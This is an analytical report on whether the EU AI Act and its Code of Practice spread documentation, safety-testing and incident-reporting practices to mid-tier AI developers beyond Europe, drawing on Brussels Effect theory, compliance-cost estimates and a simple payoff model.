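# How market-access rules spread or fail to spread safety practices to mid-tier AI developers

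## Which companies and which rules are in question?

A market-access rule is a legal duty that a company must meet to offer a product in a given market, wherever the company is based. Governments have long used such rules for cars, medicines and toys, and the European Union now applies them to artificial intelligence through its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Much of the argument about the Act concerns frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable models. Many mid-tier companies in Europe, North America and Asia train and release somewhat less capable models. It is less clear whether the rules change how these companies document, test and report on their models, and whether any change carries over to places where no law requires it.

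A company that offers a model like DeepSeek's V4 in the EU must publish a summary of the model's training content by the day the model becomes available there, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these summaries. In 2026, DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, China, could fill in the EU's template for the summary, keep V4 out of the EU, or release it there without a summary and risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

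The Commission began enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, searches for the summaries and grades them. Five days into enforcement, AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary it could find. By early December, the running list in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had grown to 80 summaries and included one for DeepSeek's V4, graded D+ for both transparency and usefulness. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that V4 was already out by 1 May, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of it. So DeepSeek either published its summary late or put it where AIAL's researchers missed it, which is possible, since they complain that summaries are very hard to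 find.

### What makes a rule a market-access rule

DeepSeek owed the summary because it offered V4 in Europe. The Act covers anyone, from any country, who puts a model on the EU market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge", according to the legal definition quoted in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025). Offering a model as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app counts as putting it on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models. Since August the Commission has also had the power to restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

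Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary. It gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and IBM among the signatories. It does not list DeepSeek or Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. A company that does not sign avoids the Code's commitments, but it must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance some other way.

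Some pledges have no such law behind them, so a company can rewrite them whenever it likes. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published an internal policy on managing serious risks from its models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the policy without mentioning any European requirement.

Other rules bind only domestic firms. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines one that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required "covered U.S. persons" with advanced models or large computing clusters to report to the department every quarter. A developer in Seoul with no American entity could have sold to customers across the United States without having to report. Foreign governments might copy such a rule, but the rule itself gives foreign companies no reason to comply.

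### Models, training compute and open weights

The AI Act's duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. A customer-service chatbot, a coding tool and a translation program may all use the same language model.

To sort such models the law relies heavily on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is

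C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. A model with one billion parameters that processes 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly where the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, and at 10^25, a hundred times more, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and adds heavier duties. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

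V4 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few releases meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Someone who downloads V4 still cannot tell which texts it was trained on, so a training summary adds information even for a model that looks completely open.

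### Three practices and what they cost

Documentation is written information about how a company built a model and what the model can do. Part of it goes to authorities on request and part to businesses that build on the model. The training-content summary goes to the public. The Commission's template for this summary calls for a contact address, a version number, the kinds and approximate amounts of data, the sources (including the web domains from which the developer collected most) and the steps taken to remove illegal content. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its model Apertus, follows the template even though Switzerland is outside the EU.

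AI Magicx, a software vendor, gives a rough estimate on its blog that a summary takes three to six weeks of work shared among legal, data and engineering staff. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a fuller estimate, but the nonprofit wanted stricter rules and based its figures on a draft that the EU did not adopt. It put documentation and quality management together at €360,000 per model. About €330,000 of that was for a quality-management system, which is not among the duties the Commission now lists for general-purpose models. The documents accounted for €20,000 to €30,000, a range taken from an official estimate for narrower AI products, so the true figure for a general-purpose model is probably somewhat higher.

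Safety evaluation means testing whether a model can cause serious harm or resists misuse. PortBench, one of the tests CAISI used on DeepSeek, tests usefulness instead, by measuring how well a model can rewrite software tools in another programming language. A safety evaluation might test whether the same model could guide a novice through breaking into a company network, and whether testers could talk it out of its safeguards. Under DeepSeek's December policy, if such an assessment finds that an unreleased model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight models in a risk area, a committee of at least seven people must approve the model before the company releases its weights.

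Evaluation takes far more staff time than paperwork. The Future Society assumed five people working full-time for three months on each model: two specialist testers on about €425,000 a year each and three legal and operations staff on €200,000 each. Their salaries for that period come to roughly €362,500, and outside evaluators add another €101,000. These are San Francisco salaries, two to three times the European level, so a developer in Paris would pay less. But The Future Society counted only additional staff, assuming that the company already employs a team of safety testers. That assumption was reasonable for the frontier companies of 2023 but may be wrong for a smaller one.

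The Future Society called the total cost negligible, at 1.34% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Its calculation assumes every developer has an annual payroll of €41 million, a figure derived from OpenAI's accounts. If the payroll were a quarter of that and everything else stayed the same, the share would roughly double, to about 2.8%. That is still small compared with the cost of chips, but harder to dismiss for a company that releases several models a year.

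An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. For example, if a developer learned that criminals had used its model to shut down a hospital's computers, it would report the attack and its own response to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Regulators can also contact developers first. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

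The cost of incident reporting is the least certain. The nearest official estimate is for the proposed US quarterly reports, which the Commerce Department expected to take 5,000 hours of work a year across no more than 15 companies. Rinehart converts this to 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. Industry groups said the estimate was much too low, and one chief executive put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500. Those reports would have followed a fixed schedule, whereas an incident report is due only when something goes wrong. Most of the expense of incident reporting probably comes from monitoring how people use the model all year to detect incidents.

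### Who counts as mid-tier

A mid-tier developer trains and releases its own general-purpose models but does not build the most capable ones. This definition excludes companies that only adapt someone else's model. It does not set an exact boundary between mid-tier and frontier developers, which changes depending on whether one measures how far a developer's models trail the best ones, training compute or revenue.

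The most direct measure is how far a model trails the leading closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it widens daily until the next strong open release.

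Three months is at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. According to Doolpa, CAISI's evaluation in May placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests used. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept to themselves, a possibility no public test can rule out.

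Moonshot is close to the frontier, and DeepSeek is further behind. Moonshot's Kimi is the leading open-weight model and trails the frontier by 93 days, so Mistral's and IBM's open-weight models must trail by more.

Ranking developers by training compute gives a different order. Osborne cites an Epoch AI estimate that Mistral Large 2 exceeded 10^25 FLOP, which would put Mistral among the developers of the most advanced models. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold, but R1 was only 130 days behind the frontier at release. V4 is harder to compare because DeepSeek had not disclosed its training compute when Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, looked into it.

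By the same arithmetic, LG AI Research in South Korea used about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train its 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 on 14 trillion tokens. Cohere's Command A, with 111 billion parameters, would cross 10^25 FLOP at around 15 trillion tokens, close to what DeepSeek used for V3, so it could fall on either side of the threshold. IBM is far below it, since the largest of its Granite 4.0 language models uses about 9 billion parameters at a time and would have needed about 185 trillion tokens to reach it.

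Ranking the companies by revenue reverses the order again. IBM took in more than $60 billion in 2024, and LG AI Research belongs to one of South Korea's largest business groups, while Mistral, Cohere, DeepSeek and Moonshot are start-ups founded since 2019. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover below €500 million can be fined more than 3% of it. At a turnover of €100 million, the fine could reach 15%.

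Capability is the best basis for defining "mid-tier", because what a model can do largely determines the harm it can cause. By that measure, all six companies are mid-tier, though Moonshot only just qualifies. Compute still affects which duties a company has, and revenue affects what it can afford.

### What would count as spread

A safety practice has spread through market access only if a company adopted it because of a market-access rule and keeps it up where no rule requires it. Economists and lawyers usually call the European version the Brussels Effect, meaning the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because of the size of its market.

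The first condition rules out many practices that companies adopted without being required to. Osborne points out that open-source developers were already publishing model cards, short descriptions of a model and its limits, before the Act's duties applied. The Future Society similarly notes that some companies filtered harmful output to please their users. A practice that goes well beyond industry custom is better evidence of a rule's effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the Code's safety chapter in that category, so custom alone would not explain why a mid-tier company began following it.

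DeepSeek shows how hard it can be to tell what led a developer to adopt a practice. EU rules specifically require a summary like the one it published for V4, so they are the obvious reason for it. But DeepSeek has also published an account of its training methods, and Chow noted in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that this appeared while Beijing was tightening oversight of the industry. The reason for DeepSeek's December risk policy is even less clear. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are also the main risks in the EU's Code of Practice. DeepSeek may have taken the list from the Code or from other developers that had already adopted it.

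The second condition must be applied carefully to anything published online. A summary that DeepSeek posts for European regulators is also visible in Brazil, but that is little evidence of what DeepSeek would do without the European duty. Better evidence would be a summary for a model that DeepSeek does not offer in Europe, or a safety evaluation that it runs before releases at home as well as abroad.

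## Why would one market's rules change a company's practice elsewhere?

A company that redesigns a product for one strict market often finds it cheaper to sell the new design everywhere than to keep making the old one as well. Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, called the resulting upward pull on standards the California effect, because California had led the United States on car emissions since the early 1970s. Much of the evidence for the effect still comes from cars.

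From 2009 the Japanese government gave buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 towards a new car if its fuel economy beat a target for its weight. Japanese carmakers sold many of the same models in the United States, where the subsidy did not apply. *Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) compares those models with others that the same companies sold in America but not in Japan. It estimates that the subsidy raised fuel economy by 25.2% in Japan and by 8.65% in the affected models sold in America, so about a third of the improvement carried over. The improvement came mainly from cars that a company built in one place and shipped to several markets, much as an AI developer trains one model and offers it worldwide.

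American carmakers sold so few cars in Japan that a redesign was unlikely to pay for itself. Ito and colleagues' results show how design costs link two markets, but because the policy was a subsidy, they provide little evidence of how companies respond to the threat of a fine or a ban.

The car industry also shows how companies can spread a rule abroad through politics. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2010) write that German carmakers in the 1980s already built cars to strict American emission limits because they exported so many there. That strengthened Germany's push for tighter limits across Europe, and those limits gave its carmakers an advantage over some European rivals, at least for a while. Perkins and Neumayer also found that developing countries that export more cars and parts to strict markets tend to have stricter limits at home.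 This is de jure diffusion, in which other governments pass similar laws, as distinct from de facto diffusion, in which companies apply the rule where no law requires it.

The effect looks weaker outside product standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined the overall costs of reducing pollution in US states from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". A state can block sales of a dirty car, but it can't control how a factory in another state operates. Testing and incident reporting concern how a developer works more than what its product contains, which is some reason to expect AI rules to spread less than car standards.

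### Five conditions, applied to a smaller company

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the EU exports its rules without treaties or other countries' cooperation. The theory has five conditions. The market must be large, its regulators must be able to write and enforce rules, and the rules must be strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away (an "inelastic target"). Finally, the company's conduct must be "non-divisible", meaning that it would cost too much to do one thing for that market and another for everyone else. All five conditions often hold for a large multinational, but they may not for a mid-tier developer.

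Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put Europe's share of the world's AI market at no less than 15%, and two of the estimates they collected were 20% or slightly more. But each developer looks at its own sales. One that earns most of its money in Europe has little choice but to comply, while a Korean developer with a handful of European customers is in much the same position as the American carmakers in Japan. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a small company might refuse the fixed cost of compliance and turn to customers elsewhere even if 60% of its profits came from the EU. A developer that offers its model as a free download may earn nothing directly in Europe to offset that cost.

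A regulator's capacity affects both how hard it is to comply and how likely a penalty is. A clear official template makes a training-content summary easier to write. Enforcement is less certain. Crum (2025) points out in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that a fine is likely only after a long exchange in which the company can respond and fix problems. If the AI Office starts with the largest companies, as a regulator with limited staff probably would, mid-tier developers can expect to face enforcement later.

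An EU rule can change what a foreign developer does if it requires something the developer's home law leaves out, even if that law is stricter in other respects. This can happen with Chinese developers, although Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that China might regulate private companies' AI more severely than the EU, and China had already acted first on recommendation algorithms. The EU rule adds nothing where home law already requires the same thing.

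Consumers are an inelastic target because hardly anyone would leave France to use an unregulated chatbot, and a developer cannot avoid the rules by moving its offices. The inelasticity condition therefore holds fairly well for the EU market as a whole, but less well for a single developer. Crum observes that users can switch AI models fairly easily, so if Cohere raised its European prices to pay for compliance, its customers could go to Google, which can spread similar costs over far more sales.

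How hard it is for a company to sell different versions of a product in different markets depends on what the rule makes it change. Siegmann and Anderljung call the point at which two versions of a product separate a "fork". If Europe required different training data, a developer that wanted to keep its old model elsewhere would have to train two models, which is an early and expensive fork. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot needs only a late fork, because the developer can show it only to European visitors. Tesla made a late fork when new European rules on driver assistance arrived, using a software update to cut back Autopilot there while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

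Crum concludes that AI applications are "far from non-divisible", which is surely right, since a company can vary a phone app from one country to the next at little cost. The general-purpose model underneath an application is much harder to split, but a developer can document or test it without changing it.

### What the 2022 forecast expected

Siegmann and Anderljung break a company's decision into two steps. The company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it compares the profit from selling the EU version outside the EU with the profit from selling a separate version there. The EU version may lose some sales and cost more per customer. A separate version means maintaining two products and proving to other regulators that the second one meets their rules. If the separate version would earn less, the company sells the EU version everywhere.

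For foundation models, an older name for general-purpose models, Siegmann and Anderljung judged de facto diffusion "likely for some". They said it would depend on how big the market for high-risk uses such as hiring became, whether the law would cover these models directly, and whether compliance would require changes as early as the first stage of training. The Commission's original draft had no duties for such models. A French proposal of May 2022 would have added some, with exemptions for small and medium-sized companies, and they thought a law like it could plausibly change how large corporations built their systems worldwide. The final Act did regulate general-purpose models directly, which resolved the second of these uncertainties.

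They expected documentation to spread because, once a company has written it, some customers elsewhere will want it and few will object. They expected the same of risk-management systems, since setting them up may account for most of the cost. They cite a study for the Commission that estimated a quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year after that. This argument applies better to Google than to a mid-tier developer, because a high setup cost encourages a company to use a system everywhere only after the company has paid it, and a small developer may never do so.

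They thought the effect was less likely to reach China because its leading technology companies mostly operated domestically, and those that expanded abroad already sold separate products there. That prediction is now out of date because DeepSeek and Moonshot release the same weights worldwide.

### A choice between four options

Siegmann and Anderljung's two steps assume that a company which stays in Europe obeys the law, although they note that weak enforcement would let it do otherwise. Adding that possibility gives a developer four options. Their payoffs, measured against leaving the market, are:

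- Comply everywhere: R − F − V
- Comply only there: R − F − D
- Ignore the rule: R − pL
- Leave: 0

R is the developer's profit in the regulated market before compliance costs, and F is the cost of complying. V is the cost of extending the practice to other markets, including any sales lost there. D is the cost of keeping separate versions. The chance of a penalty is p, and its size is L. Profits in other markets don't affect the comparison, except through changes already counted in V.

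The figures below are invented and in millions of euros, though the two penalties match the Act's maximum fines if the large firm has a turnover of €10 billion. The small firm has R = 2 and L = 15, and the large firm has R = 100 and L = 300. Both have V = 0.2 and D = 1.

| Case | Comply everywhere | Comply only there | Ignore the rule | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, F = 3, p = 0.05 | −1.2 | −2 | 1.25 | 0 | Ignore |
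| Small firm, F = 3, p = 0.2 | −1.2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Leave |
| Small firm, F = 0.5, p = 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | Comply everywhere |
| Small firm, F = 0.5, p = 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | Comply everywhere |
| Large firm, F = 3, p = 0.05 | 96.8 | 96 | 85 | 0 | Comply everywhere |
| Large firm, F = 3, p = 0.2 | 96.8 | 96 | 40 | 0 | Comply everywhere |

When compliance costs 3, the small firm never complies, however strict the regulator becomes, because it would pay 3.2 to protect a profit of 2. It ignores the rule while the chance of a penalty is below about 13% and leaves the market once the chance is higher. Enforcement alone can therefore push a company out of the market without getting it to produce any documents or run any tests. A regulator might accept that if the company's AI model is dangerous, even though the safety practice has not spread.

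If F is cut to 0.5, the small firm now complies everywhere at either level of enforcement, though at p = 0.05 it gains only 0.05 more than by ignoring the rule. The large firm complies everywhere in every case, and would do so even if the chance of a penalty were as low as 1.1%. A lower F gives it more reason to comply.

Cheap practices should therefore spread further than costly ones, especially among smaller developers. Using The Future Society's rough cost estimates and leaving V and D aside, a maximum fine of €15 million makes it worth producing a model's documents if the chance of a penalty is above about 0.2%, and worth evaluating its safety if the chance is above 3%. Both thresholds would be higher in practice because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine.

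The model leaves out delay. A developer can release an AI system, wait to see whether anyone complains, and publish the paperwork later. This saves little money but lets the developer launch sooner. The developer may also misjudge p, particularly in the first months of enforcement, when there are few cases to learn from.

### What a company can keep inside one market

V and D differ between documentation, evaluation and incident reporting, and the difference matters as much as the cost of complying.

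To confine a public training-content summary to Europe, a developer would have to block website visitors from outside Europe, and anyone in Paris could still copy the file and pass it on. So V is close to zero and D is higher. This is true only of published documents, because a developer can send a technical file to the AI Office and show it to nobody else.

Publishing a summary in Europe can also expose a developer to lawsuits elsewhere, because a songwriter in Los Angeles can read it and may find grounds to sue. Siegmann and Anderljung make a similar point about the EU's rules for online platforms. They expected disclosure duties to spread as long as the information did not seriously harm the company. A developer that worries about lawsuits has a reason to write the summary as vaguely as the template allows.

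A developer can confine a safety evaluation to one market more easily than it can confine retraining. It could release a model at home in March, test it over the summer and launch it in Europe in September, and it could leave models sold only at home untested. If the tests found a problem, it might add a filter to the service that European customers use and change nothing else. But once a developer has paid to retrain a model to be safer, it has little reason to maintain the old version as well.

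Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a company that finds a fault through European risk management may feel compelled to fix it worldwide, partly because an American court could hold that it had good reason to expect the same fault in its American products. They also speculate that a company might instead keep its European products and risk teams separate, so that a fault found in one market would not count as knowledge in another.

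Incident reports are the easiest practice to confine to one market, because the developer can send them only to the authority that requires them and doesn't need a second version of anything. In the invented example with F = 0.5, cutting D from 1 to 0.1 changes the small firm's choice. Complying only in the regulated market now yields 1.4, against 1.3 for complying everywhere. The monitoring behind the reports may still cover all users, since a developer that runs its own service can search the same logs for misuse in Lyon and in Lagos, but the authorities in Lagos would not receive the reports.

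### Are other governments copying the Act?

If other governments pass similar laws, complying becomes more profitable for the small firm. Suppose a second market of the same size adopts the same rule and penalty. With F still at 3, the firm now has a profit of 4 to protect, and complying everywhere yields 0.8. Ignoring both laws yields −2 at p = 0.2 in each market. The firm would have left when Europe acted alone, but now it stays and complies.

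So far, few governments seem to have copied the EU's AI Act. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, surveyed other countries' approaches after Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in late 2024. It found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and both bills had stalled. Peru had passed two laws that echoed the EU's, and Norway was incorporating the Act into its own law. South Korea had borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but capped fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches.

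CEPA attributes this partly to the Act's complexity and the heavy costs it imposes before launch. Crum adds that the Act leaves many of its standards to be set later, which gives other legislatures little to copy. Crum expects governments to watch one another and borrow the parts that work, which political scientists call experimentalist governance. South Korea's law fits that description fairly well, but it wouldn't appear in a count of full copies.

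CEPA also describes ways the Act could still spread. A fatal accident involving AI might prompt politicians to look for a ready-made law. Or a few large technology companies might build a single version of their products to EU specifications, and pressure from these buyers would then pass the requirements on to their suppliers. Companies could also lobby their own governments for EU-style rules, as German carmakers' interests suggest, but Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU regulation that had demonstrably spread this way, an environmental management and auditing scheme.

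The lack of similar laws elsewhere is strong evidence against de jure diffusion, but much weaker evidence about whether companies change their practices outside Europe. A developer with enough European customers may apply the Act's practices worldwide even if no other country passes a similar law. If every country did pass one, companies would be obeying local law, so there would be no de facto diffusion to find.

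Some critics oppose the spread of European rules. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, argues that poorer countries adopt these rules under economic pressure and then cannot afford to administer them. The paper, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes such rules, relies mostly on evidence from laws modelled on the GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy regulation. Kenya's data-protection authority, for example, reported a 76% shortfall in resources. In Brazil, the number of Western firms selling privacy technology rose from zero to 17 in 2021, compared with four local firms. Bhatti calls the process coercion, but *The Brussels Effect*, a Columbia Law School article on Bradford's work, uses that word only for governments that threaten or impose sanctions and attributes the Brussels Effect to markets.

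A shortage of staff and money like Kenya's is a serious problem for any government thinking of copying the AI Act. Bhatti's broader economic evidence is weaker. The paper cites a study in which restrictions on data cut South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR took effect only in 2018. Its objections also apply mainly to de jure diffusion, in which other governments adopt similar laws. If Mistral documents a model to comply with the AI Act and sells the same model in Kenya, customers there can read the public summary without their government having to write a law or pay a regulator.

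## What do the rules ask of developers outside the frontier?

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider (the company legally responsible for putting a model on the EU market) must document its model and have a copyright policy. Providers of models in the higher tier, those with systemic risk, must also test them for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Many mid-tier developers have only the lighter duties, and those that release their weights under an open licence may have to provide little more than a copyright policy and a summary of their training content.

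### What every provider owes

Article 53 of the Act covers all providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a provider must:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
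- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rights holders have opted out of having their work mined for data;
- publish a training-content summary on the official template.

Officials must keep the technical documentation confidential, and the law protects trade secrets in the information a provider gives other companies, so customers outside Europe may never see the documentation or that information.

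Article 53 mentions evaluation results but doesn't specify which tests a developer must run. A company that has measured only how well its model writes code can record only those scores. It has no duty at this tier to find out whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent.

Article 54, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before it offers the model. The representative checks that the provider has done its paperwork, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must give up the job and tell the AI Office why. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *The EU AI Act* (2026) that the role involves more than forwarding correspondence. For a small developer with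 no European office, hiring a representative may itself be a noticeable cost.

These duties mostly do not apply to companies that adapt someone else's model. The European Commission says that such companies become providers only in exceptional cases, so a start-up in Lyon that adjusts a Mistral model for legal work would not normally have to publish its own summary. The original developer has less scope to avoid the duties, because the Commission's guidelines count a compact version of a large model as general-purpose if the larger one was (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

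The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the EU market on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Mistral Large 2 and Cohere's Command A all came out before the cut-off, while DeepSeek's V4 came out after it. A missing summary for V3 is therefore not yet a breach. The extra time is much more useful to a company that still relies on income from an older model than to one that replaces its models every few months.

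### When the heavier duties apply

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four more duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". It must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it from cyberattack.

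Article 55 of the Act does not require developers to report serious incidents if their models are below the systemic-risk tier. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

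The 10^25 FLOP threshold for the upper tier applies to all the compute used to train a model, including any training after the main run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends.

A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. This option matters more to mid-tier developers than to OpenAI or Google. Mistral Large 2 has probably crossed the threshold already, and other mid-tier models will follow as chips get cheaper, even though that much compute no longer produces one of the world's best models. But the Act allows exemptions only "exceptionally", so a developer would be unwise to count on one.

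Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also put a model in the upper tier even if its compute is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act. The annex, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the model's size, the quality or amount of its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered users.

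One criterion could cover a popular model that is far from the frontier. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption is not decisive, because the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. The presumption also works poorly for open-weight models, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may never register with the developer, who then has no reliable count of business users.

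A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

### What the open-source exemption removes

Article 53 exempts providers from preparing technical documentation and giving information to other companies if they release the model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence that forbids commercial use would probably not qualify, even if anyone can download the weights. Article 54 waives the requirement to appoint an EU representative on the same terms.

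Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy, provide a summary of training content, and cooperate with the authorities. Excusing them from describing a model to the people who download it makes some sense, because those people can study it themselves. But the weights don't show how the developer tested the model, and the exemption removes the documentation that would.

A systemic-risk model gets no exemption. If V4's licence qualifies and its compute is below 10^25, DeepSeek must provide a summary and a copyright policy. If its compute is above that line, DeepSeek must meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and have a representative in Europe, unless the Commission accepts an argument that the model poses no systemic risk. The fuller set of duties could cost several hundred thousand euros more for one model. Outsiders can't tell which duties apply, because that depends largely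 on V4's undisclosed training compute.

Waiving the representative requirement also makes enforcement harder. If a developer in Hangzhou ignores a letter from the AI Office, the office may have nobody inside the EU to question. It still has its formal powers, which WSGR Data Advisor lists as demanding documents, getting access to a model for evaluation, requiring changes, restricting or recalling the model, and imposing fines. But the office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which depend on the developer replying.

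### The Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns these duties into specific steps, in three chapters that the European Commission publishes separately.

The Transparency chapter applies to all providers. It includes a Model Documentation Form where developers can record the information Article 53 requires, such as the model's design, training process and intended uses. A company with a small legal team can fill in the form without first working out what counts as adequate documentation under the law.

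The Copyright chapter also applies to all providers. Signatories commit to respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs may not collect. They also commit to take steps against output that infringes copyright and to name a contact for complaints.

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. A signatory writes a framework for identifying serious risks, deciding whether they are acceptable and reducing them. It applies the framework to each model and reports the results to the AI Office. The chapter also covers security and the reporting of serious incidents. A provider with no systemic-risk model can limit its commitment to the Article 53 duties, so a mid-tier developer's signature is not evidence that the developer tests its models for danger.

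Signing the Code gives a company limited legal protection. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance, whereas formal European standards will create one for the duties they cover. Slaughter and May adds that the Code itself says it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that it goes further than the Act in many areas. The firm still thinks signatories may earn some goodwill, and that a company runs a higher risk if it has neither signed nor prepared a good argument for its own approach. For a small developer, the ready-made form is probably a better reason to sign than the legal protection.

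### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. Its best-known change delays the main duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from systemic-risk models. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for applications in sensitive areas, such as software that screens job candidates, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. According to the preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

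The postponement did not change when model providers' duties apply, so a company that only develops general-purpose models gained nothing directly from it. Such a company may benefit indirectly, because many makers of high-risk systems can now wait longer to ask their model suppliers for the written agreements they will need on information and technical help.

The Omnibus also extended relief for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps". ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) gives the limits as under 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. These companies can now use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their required quality-management systems to their size. ACT, a trade group, had argued that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies.

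Several mid-tier start-ups might fit within those limits, but the simplified form and the lighter quality-management duty apply only to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models. A start-up that sells both a language model and a tool for screening job applicants could use the simplified form for the tool, but would still have to meet every requirement in Article 53 for the model. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, also lists adjusted caps on fines among the changes for small mid-caps, but the maximum fine for a model provider stayed the same.

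### Three American states set a higher bar

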